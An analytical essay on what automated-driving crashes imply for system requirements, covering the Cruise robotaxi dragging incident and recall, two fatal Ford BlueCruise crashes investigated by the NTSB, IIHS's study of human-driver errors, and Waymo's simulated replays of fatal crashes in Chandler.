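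The robotaxi lacked a way to use the information it had. It was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and from 4.8 seconds before it hit the pedestrian, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. The software checked only whether either of them would cross the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that a car throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. The software would not have to predict where she would land, because slowing down helps wherever she lands.

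How often the robotaxi brakes unnecessarily depends on whether it must slow for predicted collisions or only for ones that have happened. City drivers often pass close to pedestrians, so a car that braked whenever two predicted paths crossed might brake very often for nothing. Cruise's later *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerns unexpected braking that could lead a closely following vehicle to hit the robotaxi from behind. Actual collisions in the next lane are rare, and slowing only for those would still have left about two seconds here.

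Koopman also argues that the robotaxi should have slowed earlier. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to reduce speed or do whatever else is necessary for the pedestrian's safety. If the robotaxi had merely held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have reached the point of impact about 1.4 seconds later. With the same half-second delay before braking, it would have stopped roughly 5 metres short.

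The prediction that the pedestrian would leave the robotaxi's lane in time was correct. But Koopman points out that she might have noticed the Nissan and run back towards the kerb, across the robotaxi's path. Slowing for a pedestrian who is leaving the lane guards against that too, so it is a sensible precaution even without hindsight and a better requirement than one that fits only this unusual sequence.

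These calculations show that the robotaxi had room to stop, but not whether Cruise could have added the necessary behavior without making the car brake too often, or how reliably its software could have recognized a collision between two other road users.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

After a collision, the software had to choose between staying put and pulling over. Exponent's account of that choice has four steps:

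1. **Object type.** The software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. It therefore handled the unidentified object in front of it as a possible pedestrian.
2. **Location.** It worked out which side of the car had been hit from where it had tracked the object just before impact. The car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar, the laser sensors used for this tracking. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car.
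3. **Response.** A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. Because the software registered a side impact, which it ranked as less severe, it chose an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre to get the car out of traffic.
4. **Position.** The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled in its map, so the software rejected the position and drove on.

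Poor recognition of pedestrians fails the but-for test as a cause of the dragging. The software did lose the correct classification, as Uber's had in Tempe, but Exponent found that this made no difference to the decision to pull over, because the software treated an unclassified object the same way as a pedestrian. The decision depended instead on the woman's position.

The wrong impact location and the wrong map label were joint causes. If either had been right, the robotaxi would probably have stayed where it was. Pearl's probability of sufficiency helps to choose between the two repairs. Locating the impact correctly would keep the car still after a frontal collision with a person in any lane, whereas correcting the map would help only if the car is in the outermost lane.

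Both errors mattered only because Cruise had designed the car to move after a side impact with a person, without waiting for anyone's approval. Koopman suspects that the company was responding to complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic, though Exponent's published text gives no such reason. Changing this rule required no new ability to see or predict anything, because the car could already make an emergency stop and remain stationary. Exponent also accepts that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. It is therefore much clearer that Cruise could have kept the car stationary than that it could have avoided the impact.

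### What the recall changed

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the software could make a car pull over when it should stay put after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the software as a remedy and said that with the update the robotaxi "would have remained stationary" on 2 October.

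That is a counterfactual claim about this incident, and the filing neither gives results to support it nor describes what the update changed. Cruise may have improved the way the software locates an impact, or it may have made the car stay put after more kinds of collision. A broader rule for staying put would not depend on locating the impact, which the improved software could still get wrong when something hides a person in a different way. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), in the version on file with NHTSA, lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported".

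Under a broader rule, a car that stayed stopped after every light knock could block emergency crews, as robotaxis had already done in San Francisco. The filings contain no estimate of how often the updated cars would stop in traffic unnecessarily.

Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, had called the accident an extremely rare "edge case", but an event that is rare per mile can still recur in a large fleet. If each of 950 cars drove 30,000 miles a year, Cruise could expect such a collision between once every four months and once every three and a half years.

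The recall dealt only with the dragging. On 16 October, NHTSA had opened a preliminary evaluation of whether Cruise's cars took appropriate care around pedestrians in the road, citing this crash and three other incidents. NHTSA notes in its summary of the investigation that Cruise described the recall as relating to behavior after a collision. The update would keep a car still after it hit someone but would not make it approach a crosswalk more slowly.

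### Testing Koopman's longer list

Koopman derives many more requirements from the same evidence, some for the vehicle and some for the people who support it. The table lists his main proposals for preventing or limiting the injuries, with an estimate of what each would have achieved that night.

| Capability | Likely effect on 2 October |
|---|---|
| Slow for a pedestrian in the crosswalk ahead | No impact, on the rough figures above |
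| Slow after a collision in the next lane | No impact, with about two seconds to spare |
| Brake sooner when a person enters the lane | A softer impact |
| Take account of a struck person after losing track of her | Probably no dragging |
| Recognise legs sticking out from under the car | Less dragging, or none if recognised before the car moved |
| Wait for a remote assistant before moving | No dragging, if the assistant judged correctly |
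| Keep a safety driver in the car | Probably no dragging, and perhaps no impact |
| Have remote staff alert the emergency services | Little or none, because a bystander called within two minutes |

Software could recognise that someone may be under the car either by detecting the person directly or by inferring their presence. There is good evidence that direct detection was possible in this case, because the pedestrian's lower legs were in view of the left side camera from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Training it on pictures of protruding legs might therefore have worked here, but would not help it detect someone who was completely hidden.

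Inferring that someone may be under the car is more widely useful than sensing them directly. The software had registered a collision with a possible pedestrian and then lost track of her, and the car's front wheel had run over something with enough force to trigger the anti-lock brakes. This was ample reason not to move, though it didn't prove that a person was trapped. Koopman proposes that a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, is unambiguous. A car with no sensor underneath would often fail to meet this standard and have to wait for help.

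Requiring the car to wait for a remote assistant might not have prevented the dragging. Cruise's assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one recalled seeing the woman "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps. But according to notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, the remote team had characterised the accident as a minor collision, for which pulling over was permissible. An assistant who took that view might have let the car go. The first clip that the car sent was also only three seconds long and showed just the collision. The requirement should therefore include enough video for the assistant to see where the person went, and a rule that the car stays still if the video does not show this.

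A safety driver might have helped here, even though the operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, because noticing that the car has just hit somebody is much easier than noticing a rare hazard in time. A driver in the robotaxi would have felt the impact and had 1.8 seconds to press the brake before the car set off again.

Calling the emergency services fails the but-for test because a call from Cruise would have made no difference. A bystander called, and responders arrived within eight minutes. Koopman is right to require the call anyway, since there may be no bystander to make it at the next crash.

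### What the regulators were not told

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging. In meetings that day with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions. The connection faltered, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead the regulators, though some employees recalled relief that the DMV had not noticed.

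An account of the crash that leaves out the dragging suggests that the Nissan's driver caused it and that the robotaxi needed to brake faster, which was hard to achieve and would have helped least. Cruise's talking points for the NHTSA meeting included a statement that it had found no fault in the car's response. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon. Its instructions for written reports asked for details of what happened after the crash, but the reports Cruise submitted after one day and ten days omitted the dragging, so someone studying only those reports could not have derived the requirement to stay still.

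On 3 October, within hours of the crash, Cruise's own engineers asked whether the company should ground the fleet until it had a quick fix to help the cars detect people underneath them or beyond the area immediately around them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so. Neither NHTSA nor the DMV yet knew enough to challenge the decision, and the cars kept running without a remedy for another three weeks.

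The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It cited the car's behavior and the failure to disclose the dragging, which it said had hindered its evaluation of the vehicles' safety. To get the permits back, Cruise had to give the DMV a root-cause analysis of the crash and explain whether moving after the first stop posed an unreasonable risk. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

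Even the eventual disclosure was incomplete. A commentary by Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent's analysis as heavily redacted and the firm as known for working with defendants. Koopman assumes the hidden passages do not contradict the visible ones, but advises readers to treat both reports as presenting Cruise as favourably as possible. The public version of Exponent's analysis gives the woman's speed when the Nissan hit her as 2.6 mph but redacts her direction, which bears directly on whether the robotaxi should have slowed. Koopman thinks she may have been walking back towards the kerb she had come from, in which case she was already heading for the robotaxi's lane before the Nissan hit her.

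## Two fatal crashes with Ford BlueCruise, 2024

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary vehicles on US interstates at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel if they keep watching the road. Ford relied on the drivers to step in, as Uber had relied on its inattentive operator in Tempe, but Ford's cars also had a camera to check where the driver was looking.

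The details in the table come from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | 9:48 p.m., straight, lit road | 3:16 a.m., curve in a work zone |
| Speed | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45, normally 55) |
| Stationary vehicles | Honda CR-V in the center lane | Hyundai Elantra behind a disabled Toyota Prius in the left lane |
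| Deaths | The Honda's driver | The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius |
| Ford driver | No signs of intoxication; looking at the navigation screen | Estimated blood alcohol of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, cannabis in her blood, probably using a phone |
| Alerts to watch the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Driver monitoring, last 5 seconds | "Attentive", medium to high confidence | "Attentive", high confidence |
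| Braking or evasive steering | None by driver or system | None by driver or system |

### Why nobody braked

BlueCruise controls speed through adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Ford designed it so that above 65 mph it does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid unnecessary sudden braking. This rule is not in the owner's manual.

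That left automatic emergency braking, a separate system that acts only when the camera and radar together reach a confidence level of five on a scale from zero to five. Ford told the NTSB it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that level when approaching a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. In Philadelphia the sensors first registered the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of 15 metres and with a confidence of zero.

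The driver monitoring system uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's gaze. If the driver looks away continuously for five seconds, it gives an alert, then more insistent ones, and eventually slows the car. But a glance at the road of 0.2 seconds restarts the count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the navigation screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road for 0.4 seconds or less. He got no alert, although he was looking away for four of the five seconds.

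In the Philadelphia crash, the system recorded the driver's gaze as on the windshield for the five seconds before impact. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later put a stand-in driver in a parked Mach-E, matched her posture and had him look at a phone held in the same place. The system classed his gaze as on the windshield whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The test shows that the camera would have missed a phone in that position, but it does not establish that she was looking at one. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone itself.

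### What might have prevented each crash

The estimates below combine the NTSB's evidence with simple arithmetic. The braking estimates use the NTSB's assumptions of a 0.2-second delay followed by full braking at 1 g.

| Change | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise stationary vehicles at highway speed | No crash, if recognised from 64 metres | A softer impact; avoiding it would have been difficult |
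| Keep the driver's eyes on the road | Probably no crash | Uncertain, given her speed and impairment |
| Hold the car to the speed limit | Little effect | Possibly no crash, if emergency braking had then worked |
| Keep emergency braking switched on | No effect | No effect |
| Stop an impaired person from driving | No effect on the Ford driver | No crash, if the device had worked |
| Remove the hands-free mode | Possibly no crash | Uncertain |

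Better detection would clearly have been enough in San Antonio. Nothing is known to have blocked the view of the Honda over the last 400 metres, which the Ford took about 12 seconds to cover, and braking from 64 metres away would have stopped the Ford in time. The NTSB calculates that even braking from about 45 metres away would have cut the impact speed to 39 mph. It cites crash data analysed by Doecke and colleagues, in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph.

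In Philadelphia the car needed 60 metres to stop. Two seconds before impact it was 64 metres from the Elantra, and its sensors were still tracking a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. To stop in time, the system would have had to recognise the Elantra almost immediately. If it had started braking one second before impact, the car would still have hit the Elantra at about 52 mph. The injury figures for San Antonio do not apply to this crash because the Prius driver was standing on the road and the Elantra driver was getting out of his car.

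An attentive driver would probably have avoided the San Antonio crash. A driver ahead of the Ford had already changed lanes to get around the Honda. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, drivers took about two seconds to respond to a hazard after a long glance inside the car. Allowing for that delay, the Ford driver needed to be watching the road no later than about four seconds before impact. The system's second alert came early enough, at eight seconds before impact, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen.

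It is less clear that the NTSB's proposed monitoring changes would have held his attention. The board wants systems to add up short glances away from the road, which Euro NCAP, a European new-car rating program, requires for its top ratings. Euro NCAP expects a warning after a driver has looked away for 10 seconds out of 30, and the count restarts only after two seconds of looking at the road. The NTSB says that this driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That seems too high, because most of the long glance that set off the alert 29 seconds before the crash must have come before that period began. The recorded glances within the period add up to 10 to 13 seconds.

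A Euro NCAP warning might therefore have come at about the same time as Ford's own second alert, which hadn't worked. If the driver had looked at the road for two seconds between the alerts, the Euro NCAP warning would have come even later or not at all. Euro NCAP also expects an alert after three seconds of continuously looking away instead of five, which would have given him at least two more seconds. A more promising change would be to continue an alert until the driver has looked at the road long enough to take in what is ahead.

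The Philadelphia crash makes a weaker case for better monitoring. The driver was probably well over Pennsylvania's legal alcohol limit of 0.08 g/dL, so she might not have responded usefully to an alert about her phone. The driver of the Genesis reacted to the stopped cars, but lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB says only that an attentive driver traveling at the speed limit would likely have had time to start an evasive maneuver. Inattention and speed may have jointly caused the crash, but the report doesn't establish this.

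From 45 mph, the Mach-E would have needed only 25 metres to stop. It had also performed well in tests with a stationary car at speeds up to about 50 mph, so the NTSB concludes that a lower speed would have made an earlier warning or a less severe crash more likely. But if the sensors had still detected the Elantra only 15 metres away, the Mach-E would have hit it at about 31 mph, even with immediate full braking from 45 mph.

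Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control can already hold the car near the posted limit, but drivers don't have to use it with BlueCruise and can set it to allow up to 20 mph over. Even then, the car could still have been going 65 mph through the work zone. In San Antonio the Ford was less than 5 mph over the limit, so enforcing the limit would have slowed it only slightly. Limiting the car to speeds from which it can reliably stop for a stationary vehicle would have been more useful in both crashes.

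Emergency braking that drivers cannot switch off fails the but-for test in both crashes. It was on in both cars and never requested braking.

Removing the hands-free mode would have made the San Antonio driver keep his hands on the wheel, though not necessarily his eyes on the road. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers looked away for longer with partial automation than without it. It also cites Cicchino's comparison of Nissan and BMW cars, which found no lower crash rate with partial automation than with crash-avoidance features alone. This suggests that removing the mode would do little harm to safety, although neither make used BlueCruise. The Philadelphia driver was impaired and might have crashed without any automation.

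### How the NTSB chose

The board named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash and linked it to overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio it listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor, along with the Honda's position in the road. In Philadelphia it listed the driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed control with BlueCruise. Its new recommendations went to three organisations:

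- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to keep drivers from looking away for long. It should also require cars to record automation data and notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes.
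- Ford should make the same monitoring changes in its new cars, require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, and limit how far its speed control lets drivers exceed the posted limit.

The board also repeated an earlier request that NHTSA require new cars to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Such a device would most directly address the Philadelphia crash, because it would not depend on an impaired driver responding to an alert. Congress had required a rule by November 2024. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and expected to finish analysing them by November 2026.

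These recommendations do not include making Ford's cars recognise stationary vehicles from further away. Instead, the NTSB points to a federal standard, adopted in 2024, that most new cars must meet by September 2029. They will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, emergency braking only has to activate, with no minimum reduction in impact speed. The NTSB concludes that the standard addresses both crashes, but a car could meet it and still hit a stopped vehicle at nearly 72 mph.

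The NTSB does not explain how it ranked the possible changes, but it seems to have favoured those that manufacturers can already make. Ford's cars had speed control and emergency braking, and Euro NCAP's requirements show that more demanding driver monitoring is practical. This is a sensible way to choose recommendations, but it gives less weight to whether each change would have prevented the crash.

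Under this choice, the driver remains responsible for seeing the stopped vehicle, but the car must check more reliably that the driver is looking for it. NHTSA must set a minimum standard for that check, so that it does not vary by manufacturer. No recommendation asks drivers to pay more attention, and the NTSB notes that warnings and instructions have limited effect. Frequent alerts may also have limited effect. In research by Mueller and colleagues cited by the NTSB, drivers using a system that required their hands on the wheel got a warning to put them back every 3.2 miles on average.

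Requiring emergency braking to stay on is harder to justify from these crashes. It addresses a problem that investigators found incidentally, like the missed drug tests at Uber. The recommendation is reasonable because another driver might switch the braking off, but it needs evidence from outside these crashes.

Ford's recommendations cover only new cars. If Ford followed them fully, BlueCruise cars already on the road could keep the same monitoring system.

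### What became of the Tesla recommendations

The NTSB had made similar recommendations after crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, another partial automation system. In the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged. In 2017 the board asked Tesla and five other manufacturers for operating limits and better driver monitoring. After a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, in which the driver was playing a game on his phone, the board also asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring and make them mandatory.

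In April 2026 the NTSB still listed both requests to the manufacturers as open, although it considered the response on operating limits acceptable. On driver monitoring, it rated five manufacturers' responses acceptable and one unacceptable, but did not name that manufacturer in its report. NHTSA had researched monitoring but had not set a standard. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

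Ford did not make cars with partial automation in 2017, so it did not receive the requests. BlueCruise nevertheless had both safeguards. A camera monitored the driver, and the hands-free mode worked only on approved highways, a kind of restriction that also matters for driverless cars. Both crashes happened on approved highways with the camera working.

The Ford crashes therefore show that these safeguards alone are not enough, though they may well have prevented other crashes. The 2017 request for better monitoring set no limit on how long a driver could look away, so a system that accepted a 0.2-second glance could count as an improvement. The 2026 recommendations describe the failures more precisely but still leave NHTSA and Ford to set the time limits. Without those limits, no one can test whether a system has the required capability.

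When it announced its findings, the NTSB (2026) said that Ford's system had failed to detect glances away from the road. That is true of the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, but the system had detected two longer glances earlier. A standard therefore also needs to specify what the car must do when a driver responds to an alert and then looks away again.

### What the missing data concealed

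The module that records BlueCruise data saved nothing from the San Antonio crash. To explain this, Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. The module should have recorded whether the camera or radar detected the Honda, the system's confidence in any detection, and whether it gave a collision warning. Without these data, investigators cannot tell whether the sensors missed the Honda, which might call for better sensing, or registered it with too little confidence to brake, which might call for a lower braking threshold.

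The surviving data show that the car never requested emergency braking, from which the NTSB infers that the system detected no hazard. That inference is doubtful, because the Philadelphia car registered the Elantra and still did not request braking.

The Philadelphia module worked, but it saved only two seconds of data before impact and tracked only the vehicle directly ahead, so investigators could not determine when the Genesis moved out of the way. If it moved at the last moment, even an attentive driver might have had too little time to react, but if it moved several seconds earlier, better monitoring looks more useful.

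Neither car recorded whether its speed control was on or what speed limit it had detected. The NTSB infers the control was off in Philadelphia because the car was traveling more than 20 mph over the work-zone limit. This assumes the camera had detected the 45 mph signs. The car's map still had the normal limit of 55 mph, with which the speed control would have allowed up to 75 mph. If the camera missed the signs, the speed control could have been on, and making it compulsory would have changed nothing. The car would have needed better sign detection or a more current map.

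Ford was also slow to learn of the crashes. It found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was in use, but they can report only those they know about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford submitted 35 reports. Tesla learned of most of its incidents through data sent by the cars, so these figures are weak evidence of which system is safer.

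The rule the board recommended would require cars to record at least whether the automation was available and engaged, whether it did not activate when requested, what alerts it gave, and any faults in it or the related safety systems. With that data, investigators could have established whether the San Antonio car gave a collision warning. But the minimum does not include what the sensors detected, the confidence of those detections, or what speed limit the car had registered. NHTSA would have to add these for investigators to answer the most important open questions about both crashes.

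A longer recording would help too. In 2024 NHTSA increased the required length of basic pre-crash data from 5 to 20 seconds, but the rule does not cover automation data. The agency had planned to consider adding it but dropped the plan in 2025. European rules already require new passenger cars to record the status of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for 30 seconds before a crash.

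## What the crashes of human drivers say an automated driver must do

The investigations in Tempe, San Francisco and on the two interstates each began with a machine that had failed. Researchers can also start from the much larger record of human crashes and ask what an automated driver would have had to do differently. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, sorted thousands of crashes by the driver's error, and the robotaxi company Waymo re-simulated 72 fatal crashes with its own software driving.

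### Sorting crashes by the driver's error

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) used files from a federal survey in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* Mueller (2022) describes the sample in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* as 5,471 police-reported crashes from 2005 to 2007. All happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and were serious enough to need an emergency medical call and a tow truck. With statistical weights, they represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide.

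For each crash the survey gives a "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the last event in the chain that led to it. In 94 percent of crashes this was a driver's error. That figure is popular with developers of self-driving cars, but it covers only the last link in the chain and doesn't show what a replacement driver would need to do better. Mueller and colleagues therefore assigned the driver-related factors in each crash to five categories:

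- **sensing and perceiving**, such as distraction, a blocked view or noticing a hazard too late;
- **predicting**, such as misjudging a gap, another vehicle's speed or what someone was about to do;
- **planning and deciding**, such as driving too fast for the conditions, following too closely or making an illegal manoeuvre;
- **execution and performance**, such as overcorrecting or choosing the wrong evasive manoeuvre;
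- **incapacitation**, from alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep.

They then imagined that every vehicle on the road was self-driving, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions. Such vehicles would prevent the 23 percent of crashes in which sensing was the only driver-related factor, and the 10 percent that involved an incapacitated driver. The other 67 percent could still happen if designers built cars that took the same risks as people. Planning factors contributed to 41 percent of all crashes, execution factors to 23 percent and prediction factors to 17 percent. These shares add up to more than 67 because many crashes had several factors. Press reports from June 2020 give slightly different numbers because they predate the journal version. For example, Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* gives 24 percent for sensing and 39 percent for planning.

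The estimate of one third depends on how Mueller and colleagues treat crashes with joint causes. If speeding and a glance at a phone jointly caused a crash, better perception would have prevented it, but they leave it among the 67 percent not counted as preventable because speeding also contributed. They do count a crash as preventable if the driver was both drunk and speeding, although an automated driver going just as fast might have crashed too. The first choice lowers the estimate and the second raises it, so one third is only a rough figure.

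One case in Mueller's slides shows how several causes can combine in a crash. A 1993 Toyota Camry was going down a curving rural road in the rain at close to the 40 mph limit when it hit standing water about 6 millimetres deep, skidded across the opposite lane and struck a utility pole. Its rear tires had no tread left. The survey lists the tires as the critical reason, with the wet road and driving too fast for the conditions as associated factors. New tires or a lower speed might have prevented the crash. An automated car in the same position would have to match its speed to the available grip, which depends partly on the state of its own tires.

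### The dispute over the other two-thirds

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, nonprofits and universities, objected to the study the day IIHS released it. Its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) welcomes the analysis of human crashes but rejects the assumption that automated cars would improve only on perception and incapacity. Developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws, and IIHS attributes 38 percent of crashes to those behaviors. PAVE adds this to the 34 percent in the first release and concludes that automated cars would prevent 72 percent of crashes.

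That sum is too high even by PAVE's own reasoning. The 38 percent is 23 percent for speeding plus 15 percent for illegal manoeuvres, but Mueller notes that a crash can have several planning factors. The sum therefore double-counts a driver who sped through a red light. If every driver who made an illegal manoeuvre was also speeding, the two groups would cover only 23 percent of crashes. With the journal's figures, PAVE's total should be between 56 and 71 percent.

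The larger disagreement is again about joint causes. Mueller and colleagues assume that fixing perception alone would not prevent crashes that combine a perception error with other errors. PAVE assumes that eliminating speeding would prevent any crash that involved it, whatever else the driver did wrong. Each assumption will hold for only some crashes. Finding out which ones would require recomputing each crash with one error removed, and a list of contributing factors doesn't allow that.

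PAVE also made a broader argument in a blog post, which Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent* quotes at length. According to the study, only about a third of serious crashes would be preventable if automated cars are not designed to respond safely to what they perceive. PAVE compared this to saying that a marble won't roll far if it isn't round. It called the Tempe crash an outlier and said no developer had even hinted at letting riders choose speed over safety. It also claimed that automated cars have a huge advantage in avoiding execution errors.

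Jessica Cicchino, one of the authors, had already conceded part of this. According to Transport Topics' *Study*, she said at the release that the number of crashes prevented depends heavily on how developers program the cars, and that cars obeying all traffic laws would prevent more. Carrier Management (2020) quotes her as saying the goal was to show that self-driving cars won't bring massive safety benefits "if you don't deal with those issues". The one-third figure is therefore a conditional estimate, though many headlines presented it as a forecast.

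Mueller came closest to answering PAVE two years later, when she called obeying traffic laws "a starting point" and said that cars must also drive defensively and adapt to conditions. The Camry crash supports her, because a car programmed never to exceed the posted limit could have reached the water at about the same speed. Programming a car to obey a law can also fail, as it did when Waymo had to recall its robotaxis over their behavior around stopped school buses.

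The Tempe crash also supports the institute's argument, though not quite in the way it claimed. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), Uber's software had trouble identifying Elaine Herzberg and then failed to predict that she would cross. But the NTSB found that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's suppression of emergency braking, which its engineers chose without any rider asking for a smoother trip, would have been a better example.

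Some experts thought even the estimate of one third was too optimistic. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, told reporters that cars with cameras, radar and laser sensors could still miss obstacles. Cicchino added that automated cars would prevent fewer crashes while they shared the road with human drivers.

The study is most useful to someone writing requirements for showing where perception is not enough. It makes a good case that an automated driver must choose a safe speed, leave enough distance and allow for other people's mistakes. But it doesn't establish how slowly a car should take a wet curve or how early it should predict that someone will cross. Setting those standards requires reconstructing the movements in particular crashes.

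### Replaying the fatal crashes of Chandler

Waymo's researchers reconstructed a much smaller set of crashes in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). They started with all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo later ran driverless taxis, and obtained usable records for 91 of them. They then excluded roads with speed limits above 45 mph, places their maps did not cover, and motorcycles, trucks and other vehicles unlike Waymo's own. This left 72 crashes and 91 vehicles that the simulated Waymo car could replace.

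An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that Waymo would use the results or why. It worked from police reports and, when available, photographs, witness statements and data from the vehicles' recorders. For each crash, it produced one account of how everyone involved had moved before the impact.

Scanlon and colleagues called the person who made the first unexpected move the initiator, and the person who had to react the responder. A driver who turned left in front of an oncoming car, for example, was normally the initiator. The labels do not assign legal fault. The researchers replaced one vehicle at a time with a simulated car running Waymo's software from February 2021. They replaced initiators to test whether the software would have caused the same dangerous situation, and responders to test whether it could have coped with someone else's mistake.

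They could not simply put the Waymo car where the original had been. If the human driver was 20 mph over the limit, a car that kept to the limit would arrive later and might miss the collision purely through timing. This is the problem of the speeding train and the falling tree. To deal with it, the researchers usually set up each crash as follows:

1. Identify where the original driver was before any attempt to avoid the crash.
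2. Extend both vehicles' paths as if neither driver had reacted, and find where they would meet.
3. Time the Waymo car's approach so that, driving normally with the other vehicle absent, it would reach that place at the same moment.
4. Start it far enough back that its sensors cannot yet detect the other vehicle, then run the simulation with that vehicle present.

The other vehicle followed its path without reacting. For drivers who had run a red light, the researchers first timed the approach as if the light were green, then made it red for the actual test. They ran every case five times and reported the worst result, though in each case either all five runs ended in a collision or none did.

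| Type of crash | Waymo replaces the initiator | Waymo replaces the responder |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 36 avoided | 17 avoided, 4 less severe |
| Pedestrian | 6 avoided | 10 avoided |
| Single vehicle | 6 avoided | no cases |
| Rear-end | 2 avoided | 3 unchanged |
| Cyclist | 1 avoided | 3 avoided |
| Head-on | 1 avoided | 2 avoided |
| Total | 52 avoided | 32 avoided, 4 less severe, 3 unchanged |

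In the initiator's place, the simulated car avoided every crash, for example by stopping at a red light the human had run or staying in its lane where the human had drifted off the road. These results support PAVE's claim that developers can prevent many planning errors by design. But Waymo simulated typical sensor performance, so the results do not show how often its cars would misread a light or lose track of a lane.

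The responder cases are a harder test. In nine of the ten pedestrian crashes, someone was crossing the car's path without right of way, as Herzberg was in Tempe, and the simulated car avoided them all. In the four crashes that it made less severe, another driver turned left across its path at the last moment. At best, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph, which cut the estimated risk of serious injury from 11 percent to 0.7 percent. At worst, the speed fell from 43 to 35 mph, which cut the risk from 48 percent to 37 percent.

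In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. The car was waiting at a red light in one, had just started to move on green in another, and was driving at a steady speed in the third. It behaved much as the original driver had, and the vehicle behind could not react because the researchers had fixed its path. Better software in the front car could have done little. The vehicle behind was the one that lacked the needed capability, and when the researchers put Waymo's software in the striking vehicle in two rear-end crashes, it stopped both times.

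### Avoiding the emergency altogether

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a collision through an urgent manoeuvre and avoiding the conflict that would make one necessary. They count a manoeuvre as urgent if the car brakes at more than 0.5 g or turns faster than 8.3 degrees per second. None of the 52 initiator cases required an urgent manoeuvre, and neither did 20 of the 32 crashes that the car avoided as a responder. In total, the car avoided 72 of these 84 crashes without one.

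This is why they stress defensive driving, such as keeping a safe gap, not surprising others and slowing down when someone begins to enter the car's path. In the Tempe calculations, predicting earlier also worked better than braking harder.

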